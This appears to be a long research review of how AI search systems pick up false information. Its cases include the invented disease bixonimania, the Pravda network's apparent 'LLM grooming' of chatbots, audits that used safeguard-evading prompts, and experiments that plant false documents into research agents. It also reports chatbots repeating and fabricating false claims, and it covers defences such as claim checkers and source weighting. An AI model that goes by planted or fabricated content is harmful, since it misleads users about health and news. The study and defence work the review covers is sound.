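Neither paper begins by stating that the disease does not exist, although SEE Check, a fact-checking outlet, writes that the first paragraph did. The first paper's abstract contains no such admission, and the strangest detail in the second paper's abstract is the skin types. An AI search system that retrieved only a passage from the first abstract would have received the prevalence and the 92% but none of the jokes. The published accounts don't show whether the chatbots disregarded the clues or never received them.

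### Live search or training?

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that excessive exposure to blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that some prompts named the disease and others asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanović Thunström described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue-light glasses.

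Osmanović Thunström mostly describes the experiment as a test of training data. She points to Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use to train language models, but she also mentions that chatbots now take in live information from the internet. It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether a chatbot drew on its training data or on live information.

Perplexity's answer on prevalence is the best evidence for live search rather than training. It repeated the figure of 1 in 90,000, and Heilig, in *BIXONIMANIA & CO*, dates the answer to 27 April, the day after the first paper appeared. Developers take far longer than a day to train and release a model. Perplexity could also have found the figure in one of the team's blog posts, whose title was a question about how many people had the disease. But that post was only six weeks old, so training is still an unlikely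 explanation.

Copilot's sentence is weaker evidence, because a model could write the same about any unfamiliar disease a user named. It may be a fabricated answer that happened to agree with the fake research. Gemini's mention of blue light is more specific, but it proves little if the prompt already mentioned blue light. The published accounts don't match each answer with its prompt or record whether the chatbot searched. ChatGPT could still suggest the disease in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine, and by then newer models could have learned it in training.

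Asking the same questions with search turned off would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The difference also affects how to correct the error, because removing the pages should eventually stop a chatbot from repeating what it found through search, but a model that learned about the disease in training may keep repeating it.

Chatbots became more sceptical after the hoax came to light, but not all of them got the answer right. La Nación reports that Copilot said the disease was not yet a widely recognised diagnosis and Perplexity suggested it was an "emerging term". Both answers imply that doctors might recognise it later. Many news articles now explain the hoax, so a correct answer today doesn't show that a chatbot would identify the next invented disease as fake.

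### One sentence in a medical journal

On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). While discussing screen time, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". The fake disease supposedly turns eyelids pink, but the colours they recorded in their patients were brown, brownish black and bluish grey.

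Osmanović Thunström told SEE Check that the researchers "probably asked AI" for rare conditions to include and didn't read the reference it gave them. This is a guess, although SEE Check presents it as fact. The researchers could have found the preprint through an ordinary search.

The journal's notice of 30 March, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, which left the editors without confidence in the work. It does not mention AI. The three researchers disagreed with the decision. On 10 April, three days after Nature's report, Preprints.org withdrew the second fake paper, by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content".

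For the 16 months before the retraction, an AI search system could have found bixonimania in a peer-reviewed article about real patients, with no jokes to show that the disease was invented. Osmanović Thunström believes this made chatbots more likely to accept the disease as real. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have compared chatbots' answers before and after the article appeared.

### What references and statistics used to show

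An authority cue is a feature that makes a text look reliable without showing that its claims are true. Readers reasonably rely on these cues because they can't check most claims themselves. The fake papers contained all the usual cues.

| Cue | What it used to take | In the fake papers |
|---|---|---|
| **References** | Finding and reading earlier work | 19 entries, some real and some invented |
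| **Statistics** | Collecting and analysing data | 92% accuracy and "p < 0.001" |
| **Institutional name** | Getting a position there | A university that does not exist |
| **Technical tone** | Training in the subject | Terms such as "melanogenesis" and "spectrophotometry" |
| **Length** | Hours or days of writing | Full papers with sections on methods and limitations |

These cues once gave readers some evidence that an author had done the research, because the effort of producing a convincing paper was worthwhile mainly for people who had. They were never proof, since a fraudster could invent a statistic and a careful researcher could be wrong.

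A made-up example shows how signs of authority such as references lose their value as evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 pages on a medical question, half by careful authors and half by careless ones. References take work, so 400 of the careful pages have them but only 50 of the careless ones do. A reader who picks a page with references has an 89% chance (400 out of 450) of picking one by a careful author.

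Now a language model can add references in seconds, and 400 of the careless pages have them too. The chance that a page with references is a careful one falls to 50%, the same as for a page picked at random. The careful pages are as good as before, but references no longer help the reader find them.

When writing takes less effort, people also publish more careless pages. If there are 2,000 of them and 1,600 have references, the chance that a reader is right to trust a page because it has references falls to 20%.

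An institution's name is a little different, because it has always been easy to use one falsely. The risk that someone would check discouraged people from doing so. AI search lowers that risk, since many readers see only the answer and never open the page. Expertise is also easy to fake outside text. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) describes AI-generated "doctors" that look like qualified professionals and spread dubious advice to millions of people on social media.

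### Signals that are still expensive

Some signals are still hard to fake because a language model can't produce them just by writing text, such as publication on a named institution's own website. Anyone can write "University of Gothenburg" at the top of a page, but an outsider would have to break in or persuade someone with access to publish on the university's site. A reader or a search system has to check the web address, because copying a logo is as easy as typing a name.

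Original data is also good evidence, provided that outsiders can check it. A model can easily invent a table of results, and probably the spreadsheet behind it, but it is much harder to invent a hospital that confirms it treated the patients or a second laboratory that gets the same result. The bixonimania trial had tables and p-values, but nobody outside the paper could confirm that any participant existed.

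A record of corrections takes years to build and shows that a publisher has readers who report errors and editors willing to admit them. The Cureus retraction is part of such a record, although it also shows that the journal's reviewers missed a fictitious disease.

Signals that are hard to fake show that someone is accountable for a claim, but the claim can still be wrong. For example, the hotel on Brenholm publishes the false ferry time on its genuine website. These signals also favour large, old institutions over a new clinic or a local expert who may know more about the question.

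### Whether AI systems respond to authority cues

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models real web pages that argued for opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They then looked at which pages the models followed. A page's relevance to the question mattered most, while features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

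Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, got a different result with deep-research agents. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a specific false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. Each task had 15 invented publishers, five at each of three levels of prestige, and the model wrote a paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post for each publisher. Of these 6,000 documents, 5,933 passed the final checks. Posts from a commercial GEO service cost about a dollar each, but a language model can write documents like these for far less.

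One task asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The false documents described an invented feature of the chemistry program Gaussian that supposedly solved the problem. According to the documents, the feature improved accuracy by at least 17.3%, a review in Nature Catalysis had endorsed it, and 92% of research groups in the field used it. The listed publisher was a fictitious "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" for the most prestigious group of documents and the "Gaussian Software Enthusiasts Forum" for the least prestigious.

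Zhu and colleagues added up to three false documents to the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three language models. They also gave the documents to Google's Gemini Deep Research as files, with its web search still on. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own. The table shows the share of misled reports.

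| Type of document | Publisher's prestige | Open agents (average) | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paper** | High | 61.0% | 54% |
| **Paper** | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| **Paper** | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| **Blog post** | High | 53.0% | 41% |
| **News article** | High | 44.0% | 34% |
| **Social media post** | High | 37.5% | 28% |

The publisher comparison is the cleaner of the two because Zhu and colleagues told the model to change only the apparent publisher, including its name and web address, and to keep the writing equally good. With 100 tasks, Gemini's drop from 54% to 8% is too large to be chance, but its drop from 54% to 46% could be. Gemini therefore appears to have used the publisher's identity to assess the documents. That is sensible when the publisher is real, but here it led Gemini to rely on documents from invented institutions with impressive names.

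The effect of style is harder to interpret because the papers were also longer and more detailed than the social media posts. In addition, the open agents had to find the documents through search, and Zhu and colleagues report retrieval rates only for papers from prestigious publishers. The agents may have believed the social media posts less often or just retrieved them less often. Gemini received its documents directly and showed the same order, which suggests that retrieval is not the whole explanation.

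Blog posts also misled both kinds of system more often than news articles did, although most people would probably consider news articles more authoritative. In the catalyst example, however, the blog post addresses the exact problem in the question, including the command a chemist would type, while the news article describes the feature more generally. Relevance may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of style.

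The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues gave models real pages on both sides of a dispute, so a page with references competed with another page on the same question. Zhu and colleagues' false documents often described something that didn't exist, so few real pages would directly contradict them. Zhu and colleagues also changed the publisher and the whole format, which may be stronger cues than a few references, and they tested models about two years newer. In the earlier GEO experiment, adding references and making the tone more authoritative both raised a page's visibility, which also suggests that such cues can have some effect.

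Even social media posts, the least impressive documents, misled the open agents in more than a third of reports. When the agents had no false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. A single false paper misled them in 54.7% of reports, nearly as often as three did. The paper's place in the search results made almost no difference, but timing mattered. Agents were misled in 85.5% of reports when the false documents arrived just before they wrote the report, compared with 40.5% when the documents arrived in the first search.

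The models could recognise these documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models, each with access to search, all judged it misleading. Three of those five also ran the agents that later adopted the false conclusions. A model can therefore reject a document when asked to check it, but rely on the same document when asked to write a report.

As in other experiments with planted documents, these percentages don't show how often research agents are wrong in ordinary use.

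### How many cited pages did a machine write?

Machine-written papers were already appearing in academic search results in 2024. In *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, Haider, Söderström and colleagues searched for phrases that ChatGPT used at the time, such as "as of my last knowledge update". They found 139 papers that appeared to use ChatGPT without saying so, many of them on health, the environment or computing. Google Scholar listed these alongside genuine research. The method could find only papers in which someone had forgotten to delete such a phrase, so it could not estimate the total.

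Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured how often AI search cites AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment that people had previously asked other AI systems. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program for detecting AI-generated text, classified 3,056 of these (16%) as AI-generated. The share was about 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT.

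The detector seems to rarely flag human writing by mistake. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 200 human texts from before 2022, and it classified all of them correctly. With a sample of that size, the actual error rate on human texts could still be as high as about 1.5%, but that would explain fewer than 300 of the 3,056 pages.

The detector misses machine-written text more often. When the researchers tried it on 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated news, it labelled 31% of the articles as human. They therefore treat 16% as a minimum. That is reasonable, but they could not confirm that AI had written all 105 articles, and they had no way to check the 3,056 pages. None of the 200 flagged pages they looked at disclosed any use of AI.

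The detector can't reliably distinguish content a model invented from a person's draft that a model only polished. For example, a doctor who writes poor English may use a model to correct the grammar of an accurate article. Allaham and Diakopoulos stress that AI-generated text is not necessarily low quality, and they did not check whether the flagged pages were accurate, so the 16% is not an error rate. It does suggest that good prose is now a poor guide to how much work went into a cited page.

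Some of the flagged pages were on government websites, mostly on earth.gov or in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of medical papers. PubMed Central's address ends in nih.gov, but a paper's presence there doesn't mean the library wrote it or checked its claims. The archive also includes the Cureus article that called bixonimania an emerging condition.

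## The Pravda network: does propaganda reach AI answers by design or for lack of other sources?

The bixonimania hoax needed only two papers, whereas the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network only republishes material from Russian state media, government agencies and pro-Kremlin influencers, using sites that look like independent news outlets, such as Denmark.news-pravda.com. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counted 150 sites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

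Hardly anyone reads these sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, and the network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Like the bixonimania papers, the network's articles could reach a chatbot through training or live search.

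NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, says it has "confirmed" that this is the network's purpose, but its evidence is indirect. It points to the network's huge output, tiny readership and use of search engine optimization. It also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Dougan is known for other fake news sites, and NewsGuard does not report that he runs this network. A site with few readers might also exist to rank well in ordinary searches, or to impress whoever pays for it.

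### What NewsGuard counted

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways. It asked about the claim neutrally in one prompt and as if it were true in another. In the third, which it calls "malign", it tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 34% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48% and did neither in 18%.

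One prompt was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media app, which was never available in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact, and one of them cited three Pravda articles.

But only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those debunked the claim, so at most 37% of the false answers included such a link. This is partly because two of the chatbots never cite sources. The network also copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot can pick up the same claim from the original publisher. The 34% is the share of answers that repeated claims the network had spread, and the network may not have been the cause each time.

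NewsGuard took the claims from its own catalogue of falsehoods and designed a third of the prompts to elicit misinformation. It also counted an answer as false if the answer repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. NewsGuard benefits from alarming results, and it uses the audit's download page to invite readers to ask about working with the company.

### How web search turns a refusal into a wrong answer

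NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, non-responses fell from 31% to zero. The table also includes figures from NewsGuard's June audit (2025) and its July *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking rates for the two Augusts are 100% minus the false-claim and non-response rates.

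| | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2024** | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| **June 2025** | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| **July 2025** | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| **August 2025** | 35% | 0% | 65% |

Correct answers also became more common between the two Augusts. Non-responses fell by 31 percentage points, while false answers rose by 17 and debunks by 14. Excluding non-responses, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is far from double. NewsGuard (2025) announced in a press release that the "average fail rate doubles". But in its July audit, the company counted non-responses as failures, and by that definition the fail rate dropped from 49% to 35%.

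The rate also jumped from 20% to 35% in a single month. Each audit used only ten claims, each accounting for a tenth of the answers, so one unusually persuasive claim could change the rate considerably. Comparing one month with another is therefore weak evidence of a trend. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), the rate for January 2026 was just over 28%.

The fall in refusals is easier to explain. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), most chatbots in 2024 declined most questions about news and politics, and developers had trained them not to respond when they didn't "know" the answer. By 2025 they could search the web. A model with no stored information about Zelensky and Truth Social, which could once only decline or guess, now searches for pages about a ban and finds a Pravda headline stating that Zelensky "has blocked" the platform.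 Few reliable outlets will have written about a ban that never happened, at least until fact-checkers learn of the rumour. If the model relies on the Pravda page, it gives a wrong answer based on a retrieved source instead of refusing.

Once a fact-check exists, search can also help a chatbot correctly answer a question it would otherwise have refused, which may be why debunks rose too. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot both rejected the Truth Social story and linked to fact-checkers.

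### A reply with much lower numbers

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, 2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue that NewsGuard misread the problem. On 22 April 2025, they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts, running each prompt four times per chatbot in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

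The researchers grouped the prompts by how much reliable coverage was likely to exist. Three prompts were about broad claims that reputable media had widely debunked, five came from NewsGuard's report, and five closely matched obscure details in Pravda stories, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia.

| Type of prompt | Answers | Cited a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|
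| **Widely debunked claims** | 96 | 0 |
| **NewsGuard's claims** | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| **Obscure details from Pravda stories** | 160 | 20 (13%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites should have appeared for all kinds of prompts. They appeared only where few other pages addressed the question, which points to data voids as the cause.

The result fits that explanation well, but it doesn't rule out design, because a propagandist who wanted to exploit data voids would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that such a person would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the network republishes everything, including stories that Western media cover. That is a good argument against careful targeting but a weaker one against a strategy of volume, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids without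 targeting them.

In their data, Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, but nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. In 17 of the 21 false answers, no link connects the error to the network. The researchers can't rule out fabrication, but they consider it unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims. However, the chatbots would also have done so if they had simply agreed with whatever the question suggested.

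### Why the two audits disagree

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full set of prompts, using prompts designed to evade safety filters, and mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged. The criticism about safety filters applies to only a third of the prompts, but all three practices could have raised NewsGuard's figure.

Wording probably mattered too. In NewsGuard's example, the question was *why* Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while in the Harvard version it was *whether* he had. According to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), the reworded question produced no Pravda citations. The choice of chatbots may explain more of the gap, because the Harvard study left out Perplexity and Inflection's Pi, which had the highest rates of false answers in NewsGuard's August audit, at 47% and 57%. By April, the chatbots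 could also have found coverage of NewsGuard's report.

Even a perfect test of known falsehoods would not show how often ordinary users receive them. Suppose a test finds that chatbots repeat a planted claim 30% of the time when asked about it. If one in 500 questions about Ukraine concerns such a claim, 0.06% of answers about Ukraine would repeat one. The one-in-500 figure is invented, and only the AI companies have the records needed to replace it with a real one.

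### Newer audits

The largest audit so far, Greene and Shapiro's *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), covered both kinds of question. They used software to generate questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine, then put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Their summary, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), reports that fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the questions were about those narratives, and that the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Models sometimes cited Pravda sites, but they cited reliable news sources far more often.

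*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), an audit by the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media had barely covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of answers, a count that includes answers that attributed the claim and warned about it. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48% of the answers that repeated it and Claude in 28%, or about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

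For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village it had not captured. Mistral said yes in one answer and found no evidence for it in another. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it found came from Russian state media. Both Claude's answer and Mistral's "yes" count towards the 70%, but a reader would learn very different things from them.

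Two other audits produced results in between. The British think tank Demos tested models on 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit that poses as a human rights group (Euronews, 2026). Of 3,000 answers from five models, about one in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them (InternetUA, *ШІ відтворює російські фейки*, 2026). In July, the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on false stories from Russia, China and Iran, this time without malign prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

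| Audit | What the questions were about | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| **NewsGuard, March 2025** | False claims spread by Pravda, including malign prompts | 34% repeated the claim |
| **Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025** | A mix of well-covered and obscure false claims | 5% supported the claim |
| **NPR, July 2026** | False stories from three governments, no malign prompts | About 75% debunked the story |
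| **GDI, October 2026** | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a caveat |
| **Greene and Shapiro, December 2026** | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Under 10% agreed with the narratives |

The audits used different models and scoring rules, so the table can't show whether chatbots have improved. The low and high results could both be right, though, if propaganda reaches answers mainly on questions that reliable sources have not addressed.

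NPR also compared AI answers with the first page of ordinary search links. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the links did, but the AI summaries at the top of search results did so more often than the links. Google objected, as it had in 2024, that such questions are "rare", but that doesn't explain why the summaries did worse than links on the same questions.

### Reliable pages that AI search cannot read

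Coverage can exist without being available to an AI system. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers (automated visitors) which pages they may fetch. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. According to Fast Company Middle East, the study covered about 4,000 sites, and the average reputable site blocked more than 15 AI crawlers.

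A newspaper loses subscribers and advertising if a chatbot gives away its reporting, while a propagandist wants to be copied. When reputable publishers keep their work from chatbots, they may create a data void for AI search, even on a subject they have covered thoroughly.

Some AI crawlers collect text for training, and others fetch pages to answer a question. The 60% includes sites that block one training crawler but allow every search crawler, so it doesn't measure how much good journalism AI search has lost. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank, cites a more direct figure from a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream, which found that 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages for answers.

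FDD blames this blocking, together with paywalls, for its finding that 57% of AI answers about three international conflicts cited "state-aligned propaganda". That figure depends heavily on FDD's decision to include Al Jazeera, the Qatari-funded broadcaster, which was by far the most cited outlet in the category. Pravda or the Russian state news agency TASS appeared in the citations for 20% of neutral questions about the war in Ukraine. But FDD counted citations, not false claims, and did not test whether models cite fewer such sources when newspapers give them access. Access to newspapers would not have helped with Volnoye, since they seldom report that a village has *not* fallen.

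### Differences between languages

A question can have plenty of reliable coverage in English and almost none in another language. The Pravda network publishes in Irish and Finnish as well as English and French. A machine can translate a story into Irish in seconds, and the translation competes with far fewer news articles than the English version does.

Most of the audits can't show how much the language of a question matters. Alyukov and colleagues and NPR both asked their questions in English, so their reassuring results may not hold in other languages. Greene and Shapiro report that in a separate test on voting in the 2026 US election, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish.

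Language also affects what models learn in training. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a study in Nature on how state control of the media shapes model outputs. NPR reports that models in the study described China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, with similar patterns for other countries with little media freedom. In these cases, a government influences AI answers by controlling most of what people can publish in a language, whether or not it intends to. The developers of a model for European languages responded to the risk of propaganda by removing the Pravda network's sites from their training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026).

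Search can sometimes overcome the language barrier. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that had been debunked only in Turkish. A chatbot found the Turkish article and explained it in English.

### What would separate the two explanations

"By design" can refer to the publisher's intent or to the reason a model repeats the claim, and evidence about one does not settle the other.

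The best evidence of intent concerns a different Russian operation. In June 2026, Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian firm. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of the files, one project involved about 200,000 web pages for Germany and a plan to train six AI platforms on the content. So some Russian propagandists do write with AI in mind. Similar documents from the Pravda network would settle whether it does too, but they would not show that the plan worked.

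As with bixonimania, testing chatbots with web search turned off would help show whether the articles have entered models through training. Both NewsGuard and Alyukov and colleagues tested chatbots with search available, so their results can't distinguish what the chatbots learned in training from what they found through live search.

For search, the most useful experiment would vary the number of Pravda articles and the number of reliable ones separately. If flooding works, more Pravda articles should produce more false answers even on well-covered subjects. If data voids are the main cause, a few reliable articles should correct the answer however many Pravda pages there are. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This suggests that both matter,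 but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

GDI blocked 191 sites linked to hostile states from Claude's searches and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the block. The sites appeared in the searches for 30 of the 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, but it gives no sign that Claude's wrong answers depended on those sites.

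## Which remedy reduces which error

GDI blocked sites and Google demotes manipulative pages under its spam policy, both to keep bad pages out of the search results. Five other remedies affect what the system or the reader does with the remaining pages. Most of them reduce one kind of error but not another.

| | Fabricated | Retrieved-but-wrong | Conditionally correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checking claims against the cited text** | Catches many | Passes | Catches only if the cited text states the condition |
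| **Weighting sources by reliability** | Little effect | Helps if the false page is of a low-rated type | Little effect |
| **Comparing sources** | Little effect | Helps if an independent, correct source exists | May show that the answer varies |
| **Refusing or reporting disagreement** | Helps | Helps if the system notices a conflict | Helps if the answer explains why sources differ |
| **Showing publisher, date and interest** | None, or makes it more convincing | Helps readers who look | Helps with dates and places |

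### Checking claims against the cited text

A claim checker, like the HallOumi++ model in Oumi's study, judges whether the cited passage supports each claim in an answer. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a program that uses a claim checker in systems that answer questions from scientific papers. When the cited passage doesn't support a claim, the program looks for another retrieved passage that does and moves the citation there. If it finds none, it flags the claim.

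Such a program should flag the unsupported "22:15" for the Brenholm ferry but pass the hotel's "20:00".

Checkers disagree widely even at catching fabrication. When Goo and colleagues ran five of them on the same answers, the share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. On a test set labelled by people, the most lenient checker caught 54% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 10% of the supported ones, while the strictest caught 97% but wrongly rejected 75%. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) found a similar gap on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, Reddit's AI search. One checker flagged 28.8% of the claims and another 11.0%, but only 8.7% were flagged by both. Oumi's figures for unsupported claims in AI Overviews came from a single checker, so a different one might have given quite different results.

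Goo and colleagues deal with this by calibrating the checker on examples that people have labelled. Suppose they want to catch 90% of unsupported citations and have 99 labelled examples of them. They sort the examples by the checker's score, from lowest to highest, and flag every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. This rule will catch at least 90% on average if the new unsupported citations resemble the labelled ones. They say this guarantees the catch rate, but not that the answer's conclusion is correct.

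Checkers can also miss a small contradiction in a passage that otherwise fits. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that six small open models had answered from retrieved passages, replaced a value such as a date with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that still gave the original value must have relied on its memory. This happened with 1.2% to 15.7% of the testable claims, depending on the model, and the four larger models nearly always attached a citation anyway. Although the cited passages now gave a different value, a standard checker did no better than chance at telling these claims from the rest. The checker seems to have missed the changed detail, and a more capable one might do better. Abbas and colleagues instead attribute the result to models choosing citations that agree with what they have written, but the cited passages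 no longer agreed.

A checker can't use information it doesn't receive. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an assistant searched an archive for documents from 1920, saw the first 20 of 4,772 and answered that there were exactly 20. Three checkers all rejected the answer when the search output stated that another 4,752 documents matched. Without that line, they would have had no reason to reject it. A checker that reads only the middle of Mayo Clinic's list of liver ranges has the same problem, because the conditions come at the end.

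In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) show that checking an answer's claims against its sources misses many citation problems. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search, and had a language model rate 761,495 of the resulting citations. The answer distorted the source in 30.6% of these citations, and in 27.1% the type of source was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. The two problems occurred almost independently of each other. In about 22% of all rated citations, the answer represented the source fairly, but the source's type or purpose was unsuitable, for example when a factual answer relied on a promotional page. An unsuitable source can still be right, so these answers were not necessarily false.

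No model did well on both measures. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but distorted 42.3% of its sources. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A developer who tested for only one of these errors could easily pick the wrong model.

### Weighting sources by reliability

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to favour better sources. They multiply each document's relevance score by a weight for its type:

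score = relevance × reliability weight

Peer-reviewed papers have a weight of 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and unknown sources 0.35. Suppose a blog post about antibiotics has a relevance of 0.85 and a government page has 0.60. The blog post ranks first on relevance alone. Multiplying relevance by weight gives the blog post 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.425 and the government page 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54, so the government page ranks first.

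A test of this change used ten health questions and 120 documents, including ten false ones written for the test. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%, but "relevant" meant only that a document was on the right topic. False documents filled 16 of the 50 top-five places before the change and 14 after. They became less common for four questions and more common for two.

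That result is weak because the test favoured the method. Every false document was correctly labelled as AI-generated or user-generated, and the method gives both labels low weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out that someone could avoid the penalty entirely by giving a false page a better label. The bixonimania papers used an invented university in a similar way.

The weights also don't stop a model from fabricating. It can read an excellent government page and still add a figure that isn't on it.

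Someone also has to choose the weights. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set theirs by hand from general assumptions about health sources, and don't claim they are the best values. Their weights penalize unknown sources heavily. A page from an unknown source that matches the question perfectly scores 0.35, so any peer-reviewed paper with a relevance above 0.37 outranks it.

On Brenholm, these weights could do harm. A system that has never come across the ferry company would probably class its timetable as unknown, with a score of at most 0.35. A newspaper article about last year's timetable, with a relevance of only 0.50, would score 0.375 and rank higher. The hotel's page would also count as unknown, so the weights would not help the timetable outrank it.

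Models favour some sources over others even when nobody assigns weights to them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each fact to a made-up source. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which puts a new or local source at a disadvantage even if it is accurate.

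Schuster and colleagues argue that no single ranking suits every context. Lobbyists can capture an institution, and members of marginalised groups may be more credible than institutions about their own circumstances. One improvement is to vary the weights by subject. For their study of citations, Seo and colleagues had specialists in each field rate how suitable each type of source was, so a blog could be acceptable for cooking but not for medicine. But a correct page from a new clinic would still get the same rating as a misleading page from another company, because both are the same type of source.

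### Comparing sources

A publisher's reputation is an imperfect guide to whether a particular statement is true, so some systems assess statements individually. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits documents into short statements and has a language model rate the credibility of each from 0 to 10. It combines this rating with relevance and builds its answer from the highest-scoring statements.

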